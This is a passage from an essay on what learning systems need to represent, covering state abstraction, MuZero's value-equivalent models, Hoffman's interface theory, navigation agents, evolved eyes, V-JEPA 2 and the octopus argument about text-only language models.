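Suppose a robot is in the room with eight states. Its first goal is to earn a point by leaving if the door is open or staying if it is shut, and nothing it does affects the next room it enters. All three rules then reduce the eight states to two, because only the door matters.

If the robot has a second goal, unfolding a solar panel when the light is on, and must record the state of the room before it knows which goal it will pursue, it needs four classes. A third goal, fetching paint to match the walls, raises the number to eight. Each additional independent two-valued feature that matters to some goal doubles the number of classes, and with three such goals the robot can't leave anything out.

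However, a robot's list of goals may not be enough to tell us what it needs. Suppose the blue rooms are in a wing with self-closing doors, and the first goal is changed slightly so that getting out is worth 10 points. If the robot dashes, it loses 4 points but gets out before an open door can shut. If it rolls, it loses no points but takes a moment longer, with a 10% chance that an open door shuts first in a white room and a 90% chance in a blue one.

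Dashing is therefore worth 6 points in either room. Rolling is worth $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ points in a white room but only $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ in a blue one. The robot should roll in white rooms and dash in blue ones, so it must distinguish the wall colours even though its goal concerns only the door. If shut doors stay shut, it needs three classes: open and white, open and blue, and shut.

The colour matters because it predicts something else that matters. Similarly, von Uexküll's tick can't drink butyric acid, but the acid is useful to her because it signals that a mammal is near. An agent that plans ahead may therefore need many features that aren't part of its goals, especially in a world where most things are connected.

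### Finding the best action and following it

The three rules give different results if the blue rooms' doors shut less often, say 30% of the time. Rolling is then worth 7 points in a blue room, so it is the best action in rooms of both colours. The best-action rule therefore merges open white rooms with open blue ones, while the action-value rule keeps them apart because rolling is worth 9 points in a white room.

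Suppose the robot is in a corridor, choosing between a white room and a blue one, both with open doors, and it loses one more point reaching the white room than the blue one. The white room is the better choice, by 8 points to 7. But a robot that has merged the two rooms can't tell that one is worth more, so it goes into the nearer one, the blue room.

Li, Walsh and Littman proved more generally that if an agent plans with states merged by dynamics and reward, or by action values, the policy it finds is also optimal in the original environment. The policy may not be optimal if the agent merges states by best action alone. Both results also hold for Q-learning, a standard method of learning action values by trial and error.

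Walsh and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid world in which the agent could move or raise either of two counters. Raising a counter carried a penalty and was never worthwhile. For one counter, the penalty depended on its current value, so the action-value rule had to keep that counter as well as the agent's two position coordinates. A rule that preserved only the best action and its value needed just the coordinates. The best-action rule kept only one coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone produced a worse policy.

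The best-action rule still leaves enough information to *follow* a good policy that somebody else has found. A robot told to enter the white room and roll wouldn't need to know why. So an agent can need less information to carry out a task than to learn or plan it, and a finished network might need less than it did during training.

To save memory by merging states according to their action values, an agent has to know those values, which usually means solving the task first. In earlier work, Jong and Stone proposed finding out in easy tasks which features an agent can ignore, then using this knowledge in hard ones. Walsh and colleagues developed this idea into a method that keeps any feature that mattered in at least one practice task. They warn that it may still discard a feature that the new task needs if there were few practice tasks or the new task is a rare one.

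Exact merging is also rare in practice, because hardly any two situations are exactly alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) found limits on how much reward an agent can lose by merging states that are merely similar. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows more merging by giving most weight to differences that the agent's own policy often encounters, so what the agent needs to represent depends on its habits as well as its goals. For example, an agent that always moves right along an endless chain of states can treat the whole chain as one state.

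### Value equivalence and MuZero

An agent that plans needs a world model in the strong sense, one that carries information about how actions change the world. Engineers traditionally trained such models to predict the environment as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argued that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity to model whatever helps it plan.

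Many planning methods use a model only to calculate *Bellman updates*. Let $v(s)$ be the agent's current estimate of how much state $s$ is worth. For a policy $\pi$, the update replaces it with

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big],$$

the reward the agent expects now plus the estimated worth of the states it may reach next. The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions $v$, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

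A value-equivalent model can be false. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that the light goes off whenever the robot moves. If neither the rewards nor any of the functions $v$ depend on the light, and the policies ignore it, every update is still correct. Adding more policies and functions rules out more false models. If the sets include every possible policy and function, only the true model remains. This matches what happened when the robot acquired more goals, except that the robot can now leave things out of its predictions as well as its record of the current state.

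Grimm and colleagues thought this principle explained the success of several earlier systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Programmers had to give its predecessor, AlphaZero, the rules of each game, but MuZero learned its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turned an image of the board or screen into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicted the reward and the next hidden state. For each hidden state, it also predicted which moves were promising and how well the game would go. This let it search through possible sequences of moves without trying them in the real game.

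In training, MuZero's predicted rewards were compared with the real ones, its predicted values with later results, and its predicted moves with those chosen by its search. Training did not require its hidden states to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. Even so, MuZero achieved the best results of its time on a set of Atari video games and played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

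Later work has shown both the strengths and the limits of MuZero's approach. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) developed the theory behind models that ignore what a task doesn't involve. In the same year, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which added a training signal to MuZero that pushed each predicted hidden state towards the one computed from the real next image. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. A planner may need to get only rewards and values right, but learning from them alone seems to be slow.

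In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues later found that MuZero's learned model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those used in training. One would expect this from value equivalence, which only requires a model to be right about the policies in the chosen set.

### Interface theory

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has applied similar reasoning to evolution. His *interface theory of perception* compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) point out that icons help people use a computer although their colours and shapes don't resemble anything inside it, and that hiding the complexity saves time and energy. Hoffman thinks even the space, time and objects we perceive may be such icons.

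In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the theory with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. One pool is slightly too fresh for the eggs and another is slightly too salty, so neither is a better place to lay than the other. Telling them apart would not help the frog reproduce, so natural selection would not favor that ability. If the frog has only a few possible perceptions, it does better to perceive pools as "good" or "bad" than as fresh or salty.

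Hoffman and his colleagues supported this with a theorem. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, compares two animals with the same senses. Both know how probable each state of the world is, given what they sense, and how much each state would benefit them. The "Truth" animal finds the most probable state behind each sensation and chooses the sensation whose state would benefit it most. The "Fitness-only" animal averages the benefit over all the states that could have caused each sensation and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

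In their example there are three foods and two sensations.

| Food | Benefit | Probability given sensation 1 | Probability given sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

The Truth animal takes sensation 1 to mean food B and sensation 2 to mean food C, so it chooses sensation 1, which is worth 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses sensation 2, which is worth 6.6 because it more often comes from the excellent food A.

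The theorem generalises this. According to a 2017 draft, if one considers all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible sensations. That is one third for four sensations and 98% for 101. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) likewise claims that the advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

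The theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that evolution favours animals that know less about the world. The Fitness-only animal uses the probabilities of all three foods, while the Truth animal keeps only the most likely one. Anyone who cared about the truth and also wanted a good meal would keep track of the uncertainty too.

Hummel, one of the theory's critics, made the related complaint that it attacked versions of accurate perception that no current researcher takes seriously. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, the theory's defenders reply that their simulations covered every possible definition of accurate perception. But allowing many definitions doesn't make the theorem's Truth animal use its perceptions any more sensibly.

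The theorem also assumes that benefits bear no particular relation to how the world is arranged, so a fitness function can jump arbitrarily from one state to the next. In real ponds, a small change in saltiness usually makes only a small difference to eggs, so the most likely state is often a fair guide to the average benefit.

Prakash and colleagues say the theorem still holds when the fitness function changes, because it applies separately at each moment. This is true, but the Fitness-only animal can recalculate only if it still has information about the states of the world. If it had kept only a rating for its previous goal, it would have to start again.

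### More goals, more accuracy

Berke and colleagues based their reply on this last problem. Their frog also eats larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, so it now has to tell apart two pools that are equally good for its eggs. It could use a separate way of perceiving for each goal, but they argue that perception doesn't change with what the perceiver knows or wants. Two equal lines that look unequal in a visual illusion still look unequal after you measure them, and wanting to throw an apple doesn't change how it looks. Some psychologists dispute how far this holds, so Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on it.

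They tested the idea with simulated evolution. A resource came in 11 quantities, and each agent perceived every quantity as either red or green. An agent's perception counted as accurate if a single boundary separated all the red quantities from all the green ones. Agents chose between resources in 100 rounds, using the same colours throughout but knowing which payoff function applied. Agents that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions, each lasting 1,500 generations of 1,000 agents.

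With one payoff function, accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8% of simulations. With five it did so in 12%, with 200 in more than half, and with 2,000 in 97%. With just two goals whose payoff functions hardly overlapped, it became the most common kind every time. Accurate perception spread in these simulations even though about 99% of the random perceptual systems at the start were inaccurate.

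The simulations are a strong reply to the idea that evolution *always* favours distortion, but they use a modest standard of accuracy. With 2,000 payoff functions, most agents divided the quantities into a lower half and an upper half, so they couldn't tell 7 from 11. Berke and colleagues conclude that people perceive the world as it is, but the simulations support the weaker claim that an agent with many goals and few possible perceptions will tend to preserve the order of quantities.

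Berke and colleagues also assumed that similar quantities have similar payoffs. They acknowledge that if payoffs varied randomly, no way of perceiving would have an advantage. Much of the disagreement with Hoffman is therefore about which fitness functions are typical in nature, and smooth ones seem more realistic for things like salt and water. An agent that could perceive more independent dimensions than it had tasks might develop a specialised interface for each task. Berke and colleagues suggest that interface theory may apply to creatures with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

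Dalla Riva, in the preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, puts both results into one mathematical framework. Suppose an agent has to estimate a quantity $f(w)$ that depends on the state of the world $w$, and that $f$ varies from task to task. The cost of giving two states the same internal code depends on

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big],$$

the average squared difference between them across the tasks. If this is above zero and the agent has enough codes, the best encoding keeps the states apart. If it is zero, merging them costs nothing. With one task, many pairs of states have a difference of zero, as Hoffman expects. As the tasks become more varied, fewer do, as Berke and colleagues found.

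### Free to omit, and free to keep

If merging two states does no harm, keeping them apart may do no harm either. Dalla Riva writes that distinctions without consequences for fitness "can collapse neutrally", meaning that selection neither preserves nor removes them. These results therefore support the task-relativity claim only in the sense that a system may omit what it doesn't need. To predict that it will, one has to add some penalty for keeping it.

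The first term of the information bottleneck penalizes retained information, so in the room example a summary of the door scores better than a full record. Ordinary network training usually measures only how well the network does its task, which is more like using the second term alone. The door summary and the full record then both score $-\beta$, and which one a network ends up with depends on other things, such as its size, its starting values and the way training adjusts it. MuZero's training allowed its hidden states to omit parts of the board, but this does not show whether they did.

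A learner won't necessarily represent something just because it is useful. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments that varied how much people stood to gain from learning the causal structure of a changing environment. The participants didn't build causal representations of it. The formal results describe what an ideal agent could leave out or would have to keep, but real learners can represent too much or too little.

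Some researchers have argued that trained networks discard irrelevant information anyway. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, a co-inventor of the bottleneck method, reported that small networks first learned to fit their training examples and then gradually lost information about the input while keeping what they needed for the answer. As *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) recounts, Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that this result did not hold in general. The loss depended on artificial neurons whose output levels off at both ends, and networks with another common type of neuron learned well without losing information in this way.

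Saxe's group did find that networks lost information about parts of the input that had no bearing on the task, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. But this loss may be only partial. Ravichander and colleagues could still recover some information about the irrelevant letter from networks they had trained on strings of letters.

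## Machines that learn by acting, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have studied what learning systems retain by examining networks that navigate houses, simulated animals that evolve eyes, and robot arms whose software learned from more than a million hours of video.

Such systems also let researchers separate roles of action that normally occur together in a kitten. Action can be a *source of data*, because where a robot goes determines what its camera records. It can also provide a *training signal*, when the results of the robot's own actions change its parameters. Enactivists often go further and treat action as a *condition of representing* anything. A robot that learned only from recordings of another robot would have data produced by action, but no training signal from its own actions.

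### Grid-like units

When a rat crosses a room, certain neurons near its hippocampus each fire at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these *grid cells* help the rat with path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements, as the desert ant does.

In 2018 two groups asked whether a network that had to keep such a total would also develop grid cells. Both used recurrent networks, which have a memory because they carry activations from one moment to the next. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), trained theirs to estimate position from the speed and direction of a simulated walk. Some units became active in grid-like patterns, others near the walls or in bands across the room.

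In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network on movement signals to predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires in one part of a room. The network also developed grid-like units. They then connected it to an agent that learned by trial and error to reach goals in mazes. The agent took shortcuts when doors opened. It navigated worse when they silenced the grid-like units, so it was using them.

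In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained networks with many different design choices to track their position. Nearly all of them learned to do so, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the experimenters picked and tuned the training targets to produce them. Even then, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells. These results cast doubt on the earlier impression that learning to track position was enough to produce the brain's solution. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

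The 2026 review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* is more favourable to the original idea. In the models it covers, requiring an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, and adding path integration aligns their axes. But it notes that no trained network has reproduced the way hand-built models of grid cells update position.

This dispute is about the form of the representation. Almost all the networks could track their position, so they must have represented it somehow. But this is weak evidence of what agents learn unprompted, because the experimenters had trained the networks to output position or something close to it. A better test would be to reward an agent only for reaching a destination, then examine what it had learned about the space.

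### Finding the way without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, ran such a test with agents that could not see, hear or touch. Each agent moved through a computer model of a real house as an upright cylinder, 1.5 metres tall. At every step it could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It received the coordinates of its goal, its own coordinates and the direction it was facing, all relative to its starting point, but not the locations of the walls.

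Unlike the ant, then, these agents didn't have to add up their own movements, because the simulator did that for them. They had to find out about obstacles. If $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal at step $t$, the reward for each step was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001,$$

with 2.5 for stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. The shortest walkable route goes around walls, so the reward carried some information about them during training. In the tests the agents got no reward, and the houses were new to them.

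The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as a sighted agent trained on a larger set of houses (94.0%), but their routes were less direct. Wijmans and colleagues scored each trip by dividing the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the route taken, counting failures as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9% and the sighted agent 83.0%. A classic wall-following algorithm scored only 46%, even when the experimenters told it which way to turn at each wall.

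The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. They had no collision sensor, but they could have detected a collision when a forward command moved them less than usual. A probe using only a weighted sum of the agent's activations detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. With just ten of the 3,072 activations, it was 96% accurate.

Wijmans and colleagues then trained agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from trip to trip. These agents took almost the shortest routes and did not follow walls. They succeeded every time in that house but never in an unfamiliar one. Because the walls were always in the same places, the agents didn't need to learn how to discover them along the way, and didn't.

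### A map in the memory

To test how far back the original agents' memory was useful, the experimenters limited it to different numbers of recent steps. Agents that could remember only the current step almost never reached their destination. Performance kept improving until memory covered about a thousand steps, during which the agents travelled 89 metres on average. The agents were clearly using old information, but this alone doesn't show that the information amounted to a map.

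The experimenters therefore let an agent reach its goal, then copied the final contents of its memory into a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent's routes scored 85.0%. They left out the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had never touched. The second agent did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of turns to repeat.

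The jump from 62.9% to 85.0% exaggerates the benefit of the transplanted memory, since second agents that started with an empty memory also beat the first agents. Those that started with the full memory did about 13 percentage points better than those that started with an empty one. The experimenters also moved an untrained network along the same route and transplanted its memory, which helped no more than an empty one even though the network had received the same data. The first agent had needed training to turn that data into a useful memory.

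Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its route. The overlap between the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5% of the area covered by either, against 12.5% for memories from the untrained network. The multi-layer drawing network had also learned what houses are usually like. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, it often added a parallel one to make a corridor. Some of the plan therefore came from the drawing network, but the comparison suggests that a good part came from the agent.

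In a sample of 216 of the agents' trips, 62% included at least one detour that roughly formed a loop. These detours lasted 101 steps on average. When the experimenters tried to recover an agent's past positions from its memory, they made larger errors for positions on detours than for the rest of the route. This supports the task-relativity claim as a prediction, at least for an agent with limited memory, although the memory still held some information about the detours.

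Results for sighted agents were mixed. On the overlap measure, floor plans from a trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), but on a measure that weighted free and blocked floor equally, the trained agent's plans were better (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see may look again, as Brooks recommended, instead of building a map. If so, taking away a sense made the agent store more about the world, which fits the task-relativity claim. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the sighted agent also had a different network and training data.

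A blind agent in a new house can get data about the walls only by acting, so the practice-first claim is true of it almost by construction. The experiment doesn't show that the agent also had to learn from rewards for its own actions. A network trained on recordings of other agents' walks to predict what happened next might have developed a similar map.

### Evolving an eye for a task

Wijmans and colleagues chose what their agents could sense, whereas Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, used simulated evolution to determine this. Each agent had "genes" for the number, position and resolution of its eyes. In every generation, the researchers trained a network from scratch for each set of eyes, by trial and error, for up to a million steps. The agents that earned the most reward had the most influence on the next generation's genes.

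Members of every population started with one eye containing one light receptor. Some populations had to get through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. Others had to pick out "food" from three similar spheres that differed only in the orientation of a fine surface pattern. After 50 generations, most of the maze-runners had seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. The food-finders had two forward-facing eyes, with 225 receptors each. Tiwary and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random starts.

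Biologists can rarely test the influence of a task so directly, because an animal uses the same eyes for many tasks. A honeybee has to avoid obstacles and also make out the movements of other bees. But the two experiments differed in more than the task. The maze was essentially flat, and evolution there could add receptors only along a horizontal line. The maze-runners therefore couldn't have evolved a square eye with 225 receptors, but this restriction doesn't explain why they ended up with so many separate eyes.

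In a further experiment, Tiwary and colleagues fixed the number of eyes and receptors that had evolved for finding food and let only the pupils change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which made the image sharper but darker. After 30 generations the experimenters also allowed a part that could bend light. The agents did worse at first, but this part gradually evolved into a lens and the pupils widened again. The agents were rewarded only for finding food, not for good optics. Larger networks also helped, but only up to a limit set by how sharp the eyes were.

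Like the recordings from the frog's optic nerve, these experiments show what reaches the brain. An agent whose eyes can't resolve the pattern on a sphere can't represent that pattern, however large its network. Determining how much of the incoming detail a network retains would require probes or interventions.

Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, varied the body without setting a task that involved colour. They simulated a retina and trained a model of the visual cortex to predict how signals in the optic nerve would change as the eye moved over natural images. They didn't tell the model how many types of colour receptor the retina had. With $N$ types, the model developed $N$-dimensional colour vision, in which specifying a colour takes $N$ numbers. They could also raise the number of dimensions, as gene therapy has done in squirrel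 monkeys.

*Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) instead adjusted simulated receptors to improve performance on a task. This reproduced the change from four types of colour receptor to two in early mammals, and the return to three in primates. So tasks may shape which receptors a species has, while an individual with those receptors may come to represent colours whether or not its own tasks require it to. The task-relativity claim does not separate the effects of body and task, although they differ here.

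### A million hours of watching

If a system must act before it can represent objects and motion, it shouldn't be able to learn about them from video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a network could learn from video alone. They trained the network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, along with a million still images. During training, they hid parts of each clip, and the network had to fill them in from the rest.

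The network predicted activations rather than pixels. Let $x$ be a clip with parts hidden, $y$ the whole clip, $E$ the network that turns video into activations and $P$ the part that makes the predictions. In simplified form, training minimised

$$\big\| P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\|_1$$

for the hidden parts, where $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of $E$. A network that predicted pixels would have to guess the position of every blade of grass in a field. This one could ignore such details and concentrate on things it could predict, such as the path of a moving object.

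*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that such a network learns which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". The network does learn what is predictable, but nothing in the formula measures relevance. The formula favors tracking a rolling ball just as much whether or not anyone will ever need to catch it. The network leaves out the grass because it can't predict it, regardless of whether the grass is needed.

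Assran and colleagues then froze the network and trained probes on its activations, including one to predict what a cook in a kitchen video would do a second later. The correct action was among that probe's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of action, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. The probes had four layers, so some of this accuracy may come from them rather than from the network. Even so, the network apparently contains a good deal of information about what people do with kitchen objects, though it has never handled any.

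At this stage it could not predict the results of actions it might take. To add this ability, Assran and colleagues trained a second network on fewer than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. The recordings included the arm's position, its orientation and how far its gripper was open in each frame, and the change from one frame to the next counted as the action. They didn't include the arm's intended task or whether it had succeeded. The second network learned to predict the first network's activations for the next frame from the earlier frames and actions, while the first network stayed frozen.

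The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, has a world model in the strong sense. To use it, the experimenters supply a photograph of the goal. If $z_k$ stands for the activations for the current view, $s_k$ for the state of the arm and $z_g$ for the activations for the photograph, the system looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\big\| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\|_1.$$

It searches for actions that it predicts will make the scene resemble the photograph. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

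Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings from other robots, and the team fine-tuned it on the collection that the 62 hours came from. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
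|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, oddly succeeded more often at picking up a box and putting it somewhere than at simply grasping one. The experimenters also helped the system with the pick-and-place tasks by giving it photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal.

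The comparison does not isolate the value of training on video either, because Octo also differs in size and in how it chooses actions. Another system in the study, Cosmos, had trained on 20 million hours of video. After fine-tuning on the robot recordings, it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task, and it needed four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. A network's prediction task seems to matter as well as the amount of video it trains on.

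The result is still awkward for the practice-first claim. V-JEPA 2-AC needed data about actions to control an arm, but it never acted during training. It was like a carried kitten that also received a record of every step the walking kitten took. A system can therefore acquire a world model in the strong sense without any training signal from its own actions.

A defender might rightly answer that the video contained plenty of action, since people had pointed the cameras and were often doing something in front of them. But action is then a source of data, and someone other than the learner can do the acting. Language models take this further, since they learn from what other people have written.

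### One network, many bodies

If a body shapes what its controller represents, a network that controls several bodies might develop a separate representation for each or a shared one. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. The researchers then tested one robot on skills that only another type of robot had demonstrated. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded almost three times as often as an earlier model trained without it. Most of this advantage disappeared when they left out the other robot's recordings.

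This shows that skills can transfer between bodies, but not what happens inside the network. Simar Kareer and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied this in December 2025, using human hands as the extra body. They took networks that had learned to control robots and trained them further on a mixture of robot data and videos of people doing tasks. The human videos helped little after narrow pretraining, but after pretraining on a wide range of scenes, tasks and robots, they nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human videos had covered. The networks with broad pretraining also had similar activations for human and robot data, while those with narrow pretraining had distinct activations for each.

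One would expect this if a system that uses the same fact in many ways stores it in a neutral form. It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the variety of bodies, since the scenes and tasks also became more varied. Similar activations also don't prove that the network used the similarity, although the improvement on tasks that only people had demonstrated makes it fairly likely that it did.

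### The argument for enactive AI

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think that most of AI wrongly treats perception as something that happens before action. They want AI to take up four enactive ideas: learning from continual experience, the inseparability of perception and action, autonomy, and the role of the body.

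They argue that an agent has to keep learning for as long as it acts, because the world is far larger than any agent. No internal model can capture the world completely, and from the agent's point of view the world will keep changing, so training once on a fixed set of examples, however large, isn't enough.

Rafiee and Sutton's case against learning from video uses an example from Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict the sequence of colours perfectly. But if the light breaks, or someone needs to stop the traffic, the system has no way to respond, because it has learned what usually happens and not how to change it. Rafiee and Sutton call the difference between predicting events and knowing how to change them one of kind rather than accuracy.

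Assran and colleagues would agree with part of this. They added the robot recordings because their video network took no account of what an agent might do. But the recordings were enough to correct this for one robot arm on a table. By the same reasoning, a system could learn what the button at a crossing does from recordings of people pressing it. The example shows that a system needs data about interventions, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Rafiee and Sutton want to draw from it.

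They have a stronger case about what happens when a pattern breaks. V-JEPA 2-AC has to work out from the camera image which way a command will move the robot's arm. When the robot's base is out of view, the model often can't do this, and its predictions go wrong. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions until they found one that worked. A person with an unfamiliar webcam would wave a hand and see which way it moved on the screen. A system that learns only from recordings depends on someone having recorded the observation it lacks, which an agent that can act and learn from the result could produce itself.

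The blind navigators do something like this when they discover a wall by walking into it. Their parameters don't change in a new house, but training has given them a way to gather information and a memory to store it. They are a good example of what Rafiee and Sutton recommend, although they succeed by building an internal map. Like Brooks, Rafiee and Sutton would have an agent consult the world rather than a representation of it, but they also list world models among the methods that capture the link between action and perception. V-JEPA 2-AC combines the two approaches by planning with an internal model and looking again after every move.

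Rafiee and Sutton also criticise their own field on autonomy. A network that learns from labelled examples depends on others to say what is correct. A reinforcement learning agent can judge from experience whether its behaviour worked well over time, but it still judges by a reward that its designers chose. An animal's standards come from its need to stay alive. This difference may be important, but it concerns why anything matters to a system, not what the system represents about the world. The blind agents learned where the walls were even though their only stake in reaching their goals was a reward chosen by the experimenters.

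Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they haven't yet made their ideas precise enough to test. They ask what it would mean for action and perception to be more inseparable, and whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense. Without answers, it is hard to say which result would count against the claim that a system must act to represent anything.

In V-JEPA 2, the video network's activations carry information about cups and boxes, and the robot uses them to guide its arm, so they count as representations. An enactivist could say that they became representations only when the arm was connected, even though the experimenters had frozen the network and it would have produced the same activations for the same image before then.

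## Machines that learn from text without a body, 2020 to 2026

V-JEPA 2 never acted during training, but it learned from video of cups, hands and kitchens. A language model trained only on text learns by predicting the next word, or a hidden one, in what people have written. If it represents anything about cups, it learned this from the text alone, without a body or senses.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text cannot be enough. They separate *form*, the marks or sounds of a language, from *meaning*, which connects form to something outside language. Someone who types "Open the window!" wants an actual window open. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of things people intend to communicate, meaning is a set of pairs

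$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

A learner that receives only text sees the first member of each pair and never the second.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

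The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by replying with a compliment, because B often did so after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

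The story supports the conclusion that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however much telegraph traffic it overheard. It gives much weaker support to Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus's replies must eventually go wrong, because the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. If the cable had also carried survival manuals and several thousand accounts of bear attacks, the octopus might have given decent advice about bears, even though it couldn't recognise one.

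They answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that a learner without meaning, in their sense, can only memorise. But a learner that had worked out some general rules about ropes and sticks from what people wrote could respond to new messages too.

Today's chatbots usually answer such a plea sensibly. This doesn't clearly refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers train chatbots on more than form. For example, people rate the chatbots' answers, and Bender and Koller accept that such extra information can supply some meaning.

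Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub could not learn what happens when a program runs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that these tests provide partial grounding, but only for a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't obvious why the developers would have to do this, since a model that predicts the next symbol will predict a test's expected output more accurately if it has learned what the program does. Unit tests are also text, so if they provide some grounding, timetables, recipes and travel guides presumably do too.

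Bender and Koller also cite research showing that babies in English-speaking homes can learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by playing with a Mandarin speaker, but not by watching television. This is good evidence about babies, but it is little guide to what a very different learner could get from vastly more language.

### How a map can get into text

The usual reply to the octopus argument is that people write about a world in which they have walked, cooked and measured things, so patterns in their writing partly follow patterns in that world. Bender and Koller grant a version of this when they say that whatever the octopus learned reflects what A and B meant.

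Geography shows how it could work. Suppose people mention two cities together more often when both are famous and when they are close to each other. If city $i$ appears $n_i$ times in total and appears together with city $j$ $n_{ij}$ times, a crude version of this is

$$n_{ij} \approx k\,\frac{n_i\, n_j}{d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $k$ is a constant. Anyone who can count words can rearrange this to get every distance, up to a common scale. The distances then fix the layout of the cities, except that the whole map could be rotated or mirrored. Real text is far noisier than this, but the principle holds.

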